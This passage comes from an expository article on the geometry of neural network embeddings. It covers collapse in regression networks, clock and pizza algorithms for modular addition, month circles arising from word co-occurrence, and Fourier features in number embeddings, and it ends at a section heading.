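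The geometry within the subspace depends on Σ, the covariance matrix of the targets (the numbers the network should predict). The dot products between the readout rows approach a multiple of

Σ^(1/2) − γ^(1/2) I

where I is the identity matrix and γ is a constant smaller than every eigenvalue of Σ. Suppose that two targets are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 3 and 1, and that γ is negligible. The readout rows are then at right angles, with squared lengths in the ratio 3 to 1. In the unconstrained-features model, the variances of the embeddings along the two directions have the same ratio, while the variances of the targets have a ratio of 9 to 1. The embeddings contribute half of the stretch and the readout the other half.

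Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, showed that the pattern extends to several layers below the last one. They compared embeddings with targets using *centred kernel alignment*, a relative of RSA that takes the cosine between two centred similarity matrices. Scores were close to 1 in the collapsed layers, so the embeddings there keep the covariance structure of the targets. A high score doesn't mean that the proportions are identical, though. The score in the two-target example would be 0.98.

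Rangamani and Unal point out that classification fits the same description. If we write each label as a list with a 1 for the correct class and 0s elsewhere, and the classes are equally common, the covariance of these lists has the simplex pattern. So in both kinds of network, the collapsed embeddings reflect the structure of the targets, which the researcher already knows.

Andriopoulos and colleagues found that the embeddings collapsed only with weight decay, though a small amount was enough. Rangamani and Unal explain that without it, the embeddings can include any extra component that doesn't change the readout's output. With too much weight decay, the embeddings collapse but the network predicts badly.

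They also tested targets with fewer independent dimensions than numbers. One network predicted four measurements of the running time of the same graphics-processor program, and its embeddings collapsed to roughly one dimension instead of four. Rangamani and Unal take this as a sign that the network has learned something general, but the embeddings of a network that memorised its training data could collapse in the same way. The unconstrained-features model has no inputs to generalise from, yet it also finds solutions with only as many dimensions as the targets need.

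### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Collapse measures have a practical use in detecting unfamiliar inputs. A classifier trained on animals and vehicles will still assign one of its classes to a picture of a texture, so engineers add detectors that flag such inputs. Some detectors use the highest softmax probability and others use distances or directions in the embedding space, but none is best for every network.

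Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that the ranking of detectors of unfamiliar inputs depends on how collapsed a network is. Detectors based on class means or on the boundaries between classes did better when collapse was stronger and the readout was well aligned with the class means. They trained a simple model on VGG-13 networks to recommend a shortlist of detectors from eight measures of collapse, all calculated on the training images. They then applied it to ResNet-18 networks without any examples of unfamiliar inputs for those networks. The average performance gap between the best detector on the shortlist and the best one available was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for any single fixed choice. This figure assumes that the user picks the best detector from the shortlist.

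## Modular addition: circular embeddings and the dispute over the algorithm

The final embeddings of a collapsed classifier reveal little about the steps that produced them. Those steps are easier to study in modular addition, because the task is simple enough for researchers to write out possible algorithms exactly. The network receives two numbers, a and b, and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by n. With n = 12, as on a clock, 5 + 9 gives 2.

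Each number is a token with its own learned vector, and each possible answer is a class. This set-up doesn't encode the fact that 3 lies between 2 and 4. Yet after training, the token embeddings often form circles, with the numbers evenly spaced around them. Researchers disagree about what the network does with these circles.

### Adding angles or adding vectors

Put hour k on the dial at an angle of 30k degrees, so that 5 is at 150 degrees and 9 is at 270. In the *clock* account, which Neel Nanda and colleagues proposed, the network adds the angles. The total is 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, or hour 2. The network has coordinates instead of angles, so it has to multiply them:

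cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

The coordinates of 5 are (−0.87, 0.5) and those of 9 are (0, −1). The formulas give (0.5, 0.87), which is the position of hour 2. In a transformer, the multiplying can be done by *attention*, the step that moves information between tokens. Attention multiplies the information from each token by a weight that it computes from the tokens themselves.

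Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, proposed a second account, in which the network adds the vectors. The vectors for 5 and 9 add to (−0.87, −0.5), which has length 1 and points to 210 degrees, halfway between the two hours. Doubling that angle gives 420 degrees, the same direction as 60 degrees, so the answer is again 2. They called this the *pizza* algorithm because the vector sums for each answer fall in two opposite slices of the disc.

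The pizza algorithm needs no multiplication. The network can double the angle approximately by using absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU units, because

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

and a similar formula approximates sin 2t. For 210 degrees, the two approximations together give an angle of about 63 degrees, which is closer to hour 2 than to any other hour.

The two algorithms give different scores. If w is the angle between successive numbers, the score for a candidate answer c is

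clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza formula comes from the length of the vector sum, which shrinks as the two numbers move apart.

| Sum on the dial | Length of vector sum | Clock score for the correct answer | Pizza score for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 7 = 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 + 9 = 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 + 10 = 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

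The vectors for opposite hours add up to zero. A pizza network with only this circle therefore could not distinguish 4 + 10 from 5 + 11, although the answers are 2 and 4. Networks solve this problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another.

### The case for two algorithms

Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, while the other had constant attention, which gives both inputs the same fixed weight and so can't multiply them. Both learned the task and had almost perfectly circular token embeddings. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the transformer with ordinary attention used the clock algorithm and the one with constant attention used the pizza algorithm.

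They used two measures to tell the algorithms apart. *Gradient symmetricity* is the average cosine similarity between the gradients of a score with respect to the embeddings of a and b. It measures how similarly the score responds to small changes in each embedding. In a pizza network the score depends on the embeddings only through their sum, so the gradients are identical and the measure is 1. *Distance irrelevance* is the typical variation in the scores of correct answers among pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by the variation among all pairs. It is low in a pizza network, where the difference largely determines the score.

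| | Constant attention ("pizza") | Ordinary attention ("clock") |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only the first six principal components of the token embeddings | 91.4% | 100% |

There is strong evidence for the pizza algorithm. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of the constant-attention network's token embeddings, its accuracy dropped to 32.8% overall. Accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between a and b, as the pizza formula predicts. With one circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the network's scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

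The other network is less clearly a clock. In a pure clock, the cosine between the two gradients equals the cosine of the angle between a and b, which is −0.5 for 5 and 9 and averages 0 over all pairs. The measured 0.33 therefore differs from the value either algorithm would give.

Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with mixtures of constant and ordinary attention. As the share of ordinary attention increased, the networks' measurements switched quite sharply from pizza-like to clock-like, and wider networks switched at a higher share. But after several tries, they found a very wide network with fully ordinary attention that still counted as a pizza on both measures.

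### Simple neurons, discs and tori

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, looked beyond the token embeddings to the individual units, or neurons, in the layers that follow. They found that in the first of these layers, a unit's value before the ReLU is usually close to

cos(2πfa/n + φ) + cos(2πfb/n + ψ)

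They call this a *simple neuron*. It adds a wave that depends on a to another that depends on b. Both waves have the same frequency f, which sets the order of the numbers around the circle, and φ and ψ shift the waves. A clock would need a wave that depends on a + b, which no sum of separate waves can produce.

When McCracken and colleagues replaced the units' actual values with fitted waves, networks kept perfect accuracy across a wide range of training settings, so the waves preserve the information the networks need for the task. In transformers, the first layer needed only simple neurons, but later layers also needed waves that depend on a + b.

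Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, then worked out what shape a whole group of simple neurons with the same frequency produces. Write A and B for the angles of a and b on the circle for that frequency. If every unit shifts its two waves equally, its value is

(cos A + cos B) cos φ − (sin A + sin B) sin φ

The inputs affect this only through cos A + cos B and sin A + sin B, the coordinates of the vector sum. The group's values therefore form a flat disc, the pizza, however many units the group has. If the two shifts are independent, the group keeps cos A, sin A, cos B and sin B as four separate coordinates. The points then lie on a *torus*, the surface of a doughnut, with one angle for each input.

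They tested this on the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and on two simpler networks without attention, one that adds the token embeddings before processing them and one that places them side by side.

| Network (n = 59) | PCA of one frequency group in the first layer | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the two embeddings | First two components explain over 99% of the variance | Disc |
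| Constant attention ("pizza") | First two components explain over 99% | Disc |
| Ordinary attention ("clock") | First two components explain over 99% | Disc |
| Places the embeddings side by side | First four components explain about 25% each | Torus |

A clock would also produce two large components, because the circle it computes is flat, so the arrangement of the points has to distinguish the two algorithms. A clock would send 7 + 7, 5 + 9 and 4 + 10 to the same point on the circle, whereas vector addition spreads them along a line to the centre. The supposed clock network showed the pattern of vector addition. Its units also responded most strongly when a and b were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as a sign of the pizza algorithm.

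The same held across hundreds of newly trained networks, in which Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recorded the input pair that activated each unit most. These pairs clustered near a = b in both kinds of transformer, as expected if the two shifts are nearly equal, but were spread widely in the side-by-side networks.

They also used a topological method that counts the holes in a cloud of points. A disc has none, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two independent loops and an enclosed space. The first layer was mostly a disc in both kinds of transformer and in the networks that add the embeddings, and a torus in the side-by-side networks. Later layers moved towards a circle, which is the shape of the answers. The method sometimes classified the output as a disc, but in the cases they checked by hand it had missed a small hole.

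### One algorithm or two?

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the supposed clock and pizza networks use the same algorithm, and that pure clocks do not arise naturally. They extend the first conclusion to the side-by-side networks, arguing that all four kinds of network turn a torus into a circle and that a disc is just a torus flattened by a linear projection.

The results support the first conclusion for most of what happens in the first layer, but some differences remain. The researchers recalculated Zhong and colleagues' two measures, using every combination of inputs and output for gradient symmetricity instead of a random 100. Neither measure always distinguished the two kinds of transformer, but gradient symmetricity still differed substantially between them. Both kinds were also far from the networks that simply add the embeddings. In the transformers with ordinary attention,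 a few first-layer units contained a wave in a + b, which a clock needs. A disc that explains 99% of the variance might not be the whole algorithm, because a component with little variance can still matter, as the network with one easy and one hard feature showed.

The answer also depends on how detailed a description of an algorithm should be. McCracken and colleagues describe all these networks as approximating the *Chinese remainder theorem*, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Since 59 is prime, it has no smaller factors to use this way, but each circle can still narrow the answer to a few numbers that are close together on that circle.

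A single circle barely separates neighbouring answers. When a and b are equal, the correct answer scores 1 and the nearest wrong one scores 0.994. The pizza network of Zhong and colleagues had three main circles, on which each number was 17, 3 or 44 places on from the one before. If these circles are weighted equally, the correct answer scores 3 and the highest-scoring wrong answer scores 1.94. McCracken and colleagues argue that the number of circles a network needs grows only with the logarithm of n, and found that networks rarely used just one.

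They say that clock and pizza circuits can be different ways of carrying out this plan. All the networks share one algorithm at that level, but in finer detail the disc and the torus differ in a way that affects the scores, because opposite numbers cancel on the disc but not on the torus.

Neither side could have reached its conclusion from the token embeddings alone, because the clock and pizza calculations begin with the same circle, as do the networks that form discs and those that form tori. The reply weakens clocks and pizzas as an example of one geometry with two algorithms. It doesn't show that the circle reveals the algorithm, since its evidence comes from the layer after the token embeddings. The circles show which frequencies are available, and removing circles confirmed that the network uses them.

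### Why the final layer is a circle

Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Neural Collapse*, found that the readout rows of a network trained to add modulo 97 lay on a circle in essentially two dimensions, as did the token embeddings. With 97 possible answers, neural collapse would predict a 96-dimensional simplex in the final layer.

They explain this as a trade-off between fitting the labels and keeping the weights small. A simplex separates the answers better, but with vectors of a fixed length, its advantage in training loss stays bounded as the number of answers grows. It also uses many more directions, which incurs a large penalty if weight decay acts on a readout that is the product of two matrices. The penalty is then proportional to the sum of the product's singular values, which measure how far it stretches inputs along different directions.

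| 97 answers, vectors of length 1 | Circle | Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | 2 | 96 |
| Sum of singular values | 13.9 | 96.5 |
| Extra training loss compared with the simplex | 0.236 | 0 |

The circle's value in the second row is 82.6 lower, so its total loss is lower once the weight-decay coefficient exceeds 0.236/82.6, or about 0.003. This threshold is proportional to 1/K, where K is the number of answers.

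The figure is only illustrative. With vectors of length 1, even the simplex gives the correct answer a probability of only 3%. Trained networks need much larger scores, and a circle needs far longer vectors than a simplex to separate neighbouring answers. The calculation also doesn't depend on addition, so it would favour a circle equally for any 97 categories, such as kinds of animal.

The second half of Tan and colleagues' explanation makes the connection to addition. They argue that the readout organises first. The training signal that reaches the final embedding is always a combination of readout rows. Once these rows lie in a plane, the signal can move the token embeddings only within a matching plane, and weight decay shrinks their components outside it. Within the plane, the labels favour equal steps around a circle, because adding 1 to either input must move the answer forward one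 place.

This argument treats the final embedding as a linear function of the sum of the two token vectors. A linear function alone would give a vector pointing away from the correct answer for about half of all pairs, because the vector sum reverses direction when the numbers are far enough apart. The nonlinear doubling in the pizza algorithm removes this problem. Tan and colleagues also assume a single frequency, although most of the networks McCracken and colleagues studied used several. Three circles of different frequencies would take up six dimensions, still far fewer than 96.

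### Networks without visible circles

Many networks solve modular addition without obviously circular token embeddings. Among the successful transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained, 34% of those with one layer and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers passed their test for circularity. Some of the others had embeddings that formed lines or looping three-dimensional curves.

McCracken and colleagues attribute such shapes to PCA. If a plot pairs a component from one frequency with a component from another, it shows a looping curve even though each frequency has its own circle. This explains the plots better than it explains the failed tests, because the circularity test checks whether each component is a single wave. Pairing the wrong components would not lower the score, but a component that mixed several frequencies would.

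A harder task produced a clearer separation between the token embeddings and later layers. In *Learning to grok* (He, Doshi and colleagues, 2024), transformers had to compute ax + by modulo 29, inferring a and b from examples in the input. This requires multiplication, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. Every number from 1 to 28 is a power of 27 modulo 29, so its exponent can serve as its logarithm. For example, 2 is 27^15 and 3 is 27^19, so their product, 6, is 27^34, which equals 27^6 because the exponents add modulo 28.

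In models with two transformer blocks (a block is attention followed by further processing), the token embeddings formed two circles ordered by these exponents, one for even exponents and one for odd. He and colleagues could not find this structure in the embeddings of a model with four blocks. But when they varied x and y and applied PCA to the output of one of its later attention heads, they found a circle made of smaller circles, again ordered by the exponents. The four-block model was better at the task because it could combine several examples to solve a new problem, while the two-block model mostly relied on finding one example with the same ratio of y to x.

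The token embeddings may still have contained the structure, because He and colleagues plotted only the first three principal components, which would not have shown a circle in directions with less variance. But a researcher who looked for circles only in that plot would have missed a pattern that the network built a few steps later.

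## Months, years and places: geometry that comes from word statistics

Networks that learn modular addition develop circles, as expected for a task that wraps around from the last number to the first. Language models also develop circles, although they learn only to predict the next token. Engels, Michaud and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the months in a circle in calendar order (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, 2024). Years form a curved line. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark showed that linear probes can recover the latitude and longitude of cities from the embeddings of Llama-2.

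In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) propose that the shapes models form for months, years and places follow from how often words appear near each other. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the models use a calendar, a timeline and a map.

### From word counts to vectors

Two words *co-occur* when they appear within a few words of each other, 16 at most in this study. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that a random pair of nearby words is i and j, and Pᵢ the overall frequency of word i. If the words were unrelated, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. *Pointwise mutual information* (PMI) measures the departure from this:

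PMI = log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ)

It is positive for words that attract each other and negative for words that avoid each other. Karkada and colleagues mostly use a close approximation that always lies between −2 and 2:

M*ᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

For two words that co-occur twice as often as chance predicts, the PMI is 0.69 and M* is 0.67.

Word2vec, a popular method from 2013, learns one fixed vector per word from co-occurrence alone. Earlier work by Karkada, Simon and colleagues showed that its training is roughly equivalent to choosing a matrix W, with one row per word, that minimises

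‖WWᵀ − M*‖²

so that the dot product of two words' vectors comes as close as possible to their entry in M*. The best solution uses the *eigenvectors* of M*. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, here one per word, that the matrix only rescales when it multiplies it, and the scaling factor is the eigenvalue. A model with d dimensions keeps the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues and multiplies each by the square root of its eigenvalue. Each word's entries in these lists are its coordinates.

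Word2vec learns two vectors per word and scores a pair of words by the dot product of one vector of each kind, so the vectors can be stretched as freely as those of a recommender system. Karkada and colleagues get a unique answer by assuming that the two sets of vectors have matching dot products when training starts, which keeps them balanced. Without this assumption, the circle could equally well be a long ellipse.

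### Why the months form a circle

January and February co-occur about as often as November and December. More generally, how often two months co-occur depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. Karkada and colleagues call this *translation symmetry*, because moving every month forward by the same amount leaves the statistics unchanged.

A smaller example with four seasons shows what follows. Suppose that M* is 1 for a season with itself, 0.4 for neighbouring seasons and 0 for opposite ones. The eigenvectors are then:

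| Winter, spring, summer, autumn | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1.8 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 1 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0.2 |

The first is the same for every season, so it disappears when we subtract the average embedding. The next two are a cosine and a sine wave that each go through one cycle a year. Together they put winter at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1), up to scale. These points are evenly spaced on a circle, which accounts for 91% of the remaining variance.

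The same works for twelve months. Let C(d) be the value of M* for months d places apart. To test whether a cosine wave is an eigenvector, multiply it by the matrix. The result for month i is

Σ_d C(d) cos(2π(i + d)/12)

The cosine of a sum expands into a cosine part and a sine part. The sine parts cancel, because a month d places ahead and one d places behind have the same C(d). This leaves

cos(2πi/12) × Σ_d C(d) cos(2πd/12)

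which is the original wave multiplied by a number that doesn't depend on i. That number is the eigenvalue λ. The sine wave has the same eigenvalue, so month i has the coordinates

√(λ/6) × (cos(2πi/12), sin(2πi/12))

Faster waves, with two or more cycles a year, are also eigenvectors. But co-occurrence falls smoothly and roughly exponentially with the distance between months, so the slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues. The first two principal components therefore show a circle, and the third bends it into the shape of a Pringle.

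Years don't wrap around, so their waves don't have to complete whole cycles and the curve stays open. The curve's first two components form an arc, and later ones add ripples. A linear probe can read a date from this curve because a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, and each faster wave improves the approximation.

### How well the predictions fit

Karkada and colleagues built word embeddings from 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia and compared them with the internal embeddings of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. In both sets, the months formed a circle and the years formed a rippled curve, as predicted. A model that used only the distances between the 48 contiguous US states predicted the main patterns of variation across the map.

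These comparisons were mostly visual, but Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) measured the match for the months in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*. Using a smaller sample of Wikipedia, they found an average cosine similarity of 0.96 between the predicted and actual positions in the first four components, compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the labels.

Irregularities in these shapes also suggest that the geometry comes from the text. "May" sits off the circle in word embeddings because it is also a verb. In Gemma, the distortion fades if the prompt makes clear that the word is a month. The curve of years has kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers at unusual length. Text statistics are not the only influence, though. Gemma gives similar embeddings to 1735, 1835 and 1935 because it tokenizes each digit separately.

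The proofs cover only word embeddings. Karkada and colleagues did not retrain Gemma on altered text, so for large models the evidence is that the shapes match.

### Removing the sentences that mention two months

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle depends on months appearing together by simulating the removal of every sentence that mentions two of them. They edited the matrix instead of the text, setting Pᵢⱼ to PᵢPⱼ for every pair of months, which makes all the month-to-month entries of M* zero. They then computed new embeddings with 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order (the researchers left "May" out when finding the components), and the dot products between months came close to the deleted values.

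Other words still contained the information. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" appears more often near "August". The time of year affects so many words that it produces a large pattern in the matrix, and the months are a tiny part of that pattern.

In the four-season example, suppose that each season has 99 other words with the same co-occurrence pattern. The circle's eigenvalue then rises from 1 to 100. A word's coordinate is a weighted sum over all the words it co-occurs with, and the four season names contribute only 1% of the sum for "winter", so deleting their entries barely changes the coordinate.

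The embeddings have too few dimensions to reproduce the deleted entries as zeros, so they keep only the strongest patterns in the whole vocabulary. The seasonal pattern is one of them.

Karkada and colleagues checked this explanation by computing embeddings from small sets of words, again with the month-to-month entries deleted. They could recover the order of the months from only ten strongly seasonal words, but not from the number words "one" to "seventeen", which have no season.

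### Bach's chords and the night sky

In October 2026, Storan and colleagues extended the theory to any symmetry, meaning any set of rearrangements of the words that leaves their co-occurrence unchanged. Each symmetry has its own equivalent of sine and cosine waves, called *irreducible representations*. These give the words' coordinates in the embedding space.

One example is the 24 major and minor triads (three-note chords) in 371 chorales by Bach. Moving every chord up by the same interval should leave the statistics roughly unchanged, and so should a mirror operation that swaps major and minor chords. A matrix with these symmetries can be described with 19 numbers instead of 300, yet it explained 82% of the variance in the matrix measured from the chorales. The theory predicts two interleaved circles of equal size, one for major chords and one for minor, and the chord embeddings matched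 this with an average cosine similarity of 0.98. The chords around each circle followed the order of the *circle of fifths*, which music students learn as a map of related keys.

Storan and colleagues found the same shape in ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences, with a similarity of 0.91. They predicted the shape from ChordBERT's own similarity matrix, though, so the result confirms that the embeddings are symmetrical but not that the chord statistics caused the symmetry.

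In the other example, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, gave seven open models prompts such as "the closest constellation to X is" for 188 stars, constellations and other objects. In six of the models, a linear regression on a few principal components could place objects left out of the fit on the celestial sphere, with a median error of 12 to 21 degrees at best. They asked whether word statistics could explain this.

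If co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two objects, the theory predicts *spherical harmonics*, which are waves on a sphere. The three that vary most slowly are the x, y and z coordinates of each object, and together they give the sphere. Faster-varying harmonics should appear in later components. Storan and colleagues found this order in five of the seven models. In Mistral Large 2, positions on the sphere matched the true positions with an average cosine similarity of 0.92.

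They also looked for the sphere in text. Four old stargazing guides, totaling 131,000 words, gave a similarity of 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled labels. They had chosen these four from 24 astronomy books because co-occurrence in them tracked the angles between objects, which weakens this evidence. A Wikipedia sample 130 times larger showed no such relationship. Their simulations suggest that 32 to 64 times as much text like the guides would produce a sphere as clear as the one in Mistral.

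### Evidence about the text or about the network?

Word2vec's embeddings of the months form a circle, even though word2vec has no layers that could use the circle to calculate anything. Finding the same circle in a language model is therefore good evidence about the model's training text, but much weaker evidence about how the model uses the circle.

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) applied this reasoning to the locations of cities and the years in which historical figures died, repeating Gurnee and Tegmark's probes with fixed word vectors instead of the language model's embeddings.

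| Source of the vectors | Variance explained, latitude / longitude | Median error for places | Variance explained, year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of the words in the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per place or person | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B, a language model | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B, a language model | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

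Llama-2 is clearly better on places, but these scores mostly reward putting a place in the right country. Guessing the average position of the correct country would explain 96% of the variance in latitude. When Barenholtz left out a whole continent and trained the probes on the others, the probes for every set of vectors did worse than guessing the average position of the places left out. A probe that had found a map of the world should have done better. Barenholtz concludes that a successful probe cannot show that a language model has such a map, but not that language models lack one. Wikipedia2Vec also has an advantage, because it is given the place or person each name refers to.

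A model can represent a structure clearly and still fail at tasks that use it, or represent it weakly and do well. GPT-2 represents the months in a circle, yet Engels and colleagues found that it answered only 10 of 144 questions like "Four months from January is" correctly, no better than guessing. Of the seven models, only OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has a weak sky sphere, but when Berdnikov and Liokumovich asked it for coordinates directly, it placed over 70% of the objects within one degree.

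### Shapes that models do use

Researchers have also shown that models use some of these shapes. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, Engels and colleagues moved a month or weekday to the position of a different one on its circle and replaced the rest of the embedding with its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole embedding. The circle therefore encodes which month the question mentions.

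The clearest case of geometry that word co-occurrence can't fully explain is a curve for counting characters. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. Its embeddings for different numbers of characters since the last line break lie along a twisting curve in about six dimensions. Another curve represents the line width. Attention heads rotate one curve against the other so that their dot product is largest when a certain number of characters remain, and the model compares that number with the length of the next word. When the researchers moved the embedding to the position for a different count on the first curve, the model's prediction about breaking the line changed. No word in the text states the count, so the model has to compute it.

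But even when a circle of months affects the answer, the model may not add months by moving around it. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B adds six months to August by converting August to 8, adding 6 to get 14, and then converting 14 to February. When they moved the relevant part of the embedding from a question about months into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to output 14 (or, oddly, 114). The circle for the answer appeared only several layers after the model had computed the sum. These results are compatible with the interventions by Engels and colleagues, because changing August to another month on the circle would change the answer under either method.

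The addition uses circles of a different kind, which represent numbers with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (November 2026), Todd, Haklay and colleagues trained the same model to make these number circles more regular, without training it on the answers. Its accuracy on month questions, including some with offsets of several years, rose from 36.3% to 73.3%, slightly above the 71.9% from ordinary training on the answers. When they copied only the improved circles into the original model, accuracy rose only to 37.3%. Copying the 16 directions in which the two models' embeddings differed most recovered most of the gain. Training on the circles had therefore improved something else in the model.

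## Number embeddings: the effects of data, architecture, optimizer and tokenizer

The token embedding tables of many language models also contain number patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10, like the circles that Todd and colleagues made more regular. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found these patterns in GPT-2-XL and several other models, and argued that the models use them to add.

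To find out where the pattern comes from, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (*Convergent Evolution*, 2026) trained language models with about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of educational web pages, changing one thing at a time. They mainly studied the token embedding table. The models used the Llama 3 tokenizer, which gives every whole number from 0 to 999 its own token and splits longer numbers into several tokens. Nothing therefore links the tokens for 37 and 47 when training starts, and the model has to learn from the text that they are related.

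### Peaks and probes

A Fourier transform tests whether the thousand vectors contain a pattern that repeats every T numbers. It multiplies each vector by a wave with period T and adds up the results:

F = (1/√N) Σₙ e(n) exp(−2πi n/T)

Here e(n) is the vector for the number n, and N is 1,000. The squared length of F is the *power* at period T. For T = 2, the wave is +1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones, so the power is high if the average vector for even numbers differs from the average for odd numbers.

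The power had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every model that Fu and colleagues checked, including transformers such as GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, recurrent models such as Mamba, and older word vectors such as GloVe. The same three peaks appeared when the researchers replaced each number's vector with a single value, the number's frequency in the training text. This is probably because people write round numbers more often than others.

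The researchers also trained linear probes, which are linear classifiers that take a number's vector and predict the remainder when that number is divided by T. For T = 10, the remainder is the last digit. They tested each probe on numbers it had not trained on. The held-out test matters because the vectors have 1,024 dimensions, enough for a linear probe to fit almost any labelling of a thousand numbers.

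Guessing is right half the time for T = 2 but only a tenth of the time for T = 10. To make the scores comparable, Fu and colleagues report *Cohen's kappa*, which for equally large classes is

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

κ is 0% for guessing and 100% for a perfect probe. An accuracy of 55% gives a κ of 10% for T = 2 and 50% for T = 10.

The transformer reached a κ of 96% for T = 2 and 85% for T = 10. Gated DeltaNet, a recent *recurrent* model, reached 95% and 78%. Recurrent models read text one token at a time and keep a running summary. An LSTM, a recurrent design from 1997, stayed at chance for every T, although its power at period 10 was higher than the transformer's. The raw frequencies also stayed at chance.

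Embeddings can contain the relevant information even when κ is low. For T = 5, the transformer's κ was only 63.5%, which corresponds to an accuracy of 71%. But the probe for T = 10 gave the right last digit 87% of the time, and the last digit determines the remainder after division by 5. The five-class probe did worse because it had to put numbers ending in 2 and 7, for example, into one class, and a linear classifier can't always group two separate clusters while leaving out the others.

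### Why a peak is not enough

Fu and colleagues proved that a peak is necessary but not sufficient for a successful linear probe. Their proof sorts the numbers into T classes by their remainder when divided by T, then compares two kinds of scatter. *Between-class scatter* measures how far the class averages lie from the overall average, and *within-class scatter* measures how far individual vectors lie from their own class average. The Fourier power measures only between-class scatter. The sum of the power at period T and its harmonics (for T = 10, these include periods 5 and 2), divided by N, equals the total between-class scatter.

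A one-dimensional example shows how a clear peak can occur even when a probe is useless. Suppose the embeddings of even numbers are normally distributed around 0 and those of odd numbers around 0.2.

| | Little scatter | Much scatter |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation within each class | 0.02 | 1 |
| Between-class scatter | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Expected power at period 2 | 10 | 11 |
| Average power at other periods | 0.0004 | 1 |
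| Accuracy of the best threshold | almost 100% | 54% |
| κ | almost 100% | 8% |

Both versions have an obvious peak, and in the second it is still 11 times the background. The transform combines evidence from all thousand numbers, so it can detect a small average difference, whereas the probe has to classify each number separately. With 100,000 numbers, the second peak would be about a thousand times the background, but the threshold would still be right only 54% of the time.

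The proof uses a construction without randomness, in which

e(n) = A × (n mod T) + B × (the whole part of n/T)

With T = 2, A = 1 and B = 10, the numbers from 0 have the embeddings 0, 1, 10, 11, 20, 21 and so on. Even and odd numbers alternate along the line, so no single threshold separates them. Increasing B does not change the power at period T. With a thousand numbers and T = 10, a large enough B limits any linear classifier to 10.9% accuracy.

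The other half of the theorem holds for loss, but not quite for accuracy. Fu and colleagues state that without any power at period T and its harmonics, no linear probe can beat chance, because all the class averages coincide. A probe can still beat chance in accuracy. If three even numbers have the embeddings −1, −1 and 2, and three odd ones have 1, 1 and −2, both averages are 0, yet a threshold at 0 classifies four of the six correctly. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing information from embeddings, shows that when the class averages are equal, no linear predictor can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss. These probes use logistic regression, which minimises a convex loss.

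A probe can use the direction that best separates the classes. The *Fisher discriminant* is the largest ratio of between-class to within-class variance along any direction. For T = 10, the LSTM's Fisher discriminant was about a hundredth of the transformer's. The LSTM's within-class variance was 8,569 times as large in the direction where it was greatest as in the direction where it was smallest, and the periodic signal lay in the high-variance directions, where the scatter obscured it. The power doesn't reflect this because it is summed over all dimensions. An invertible linear change to the whole table can also raise or lower a peak, but it doesn't change the Fisher discriminant.

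### Changing the training text

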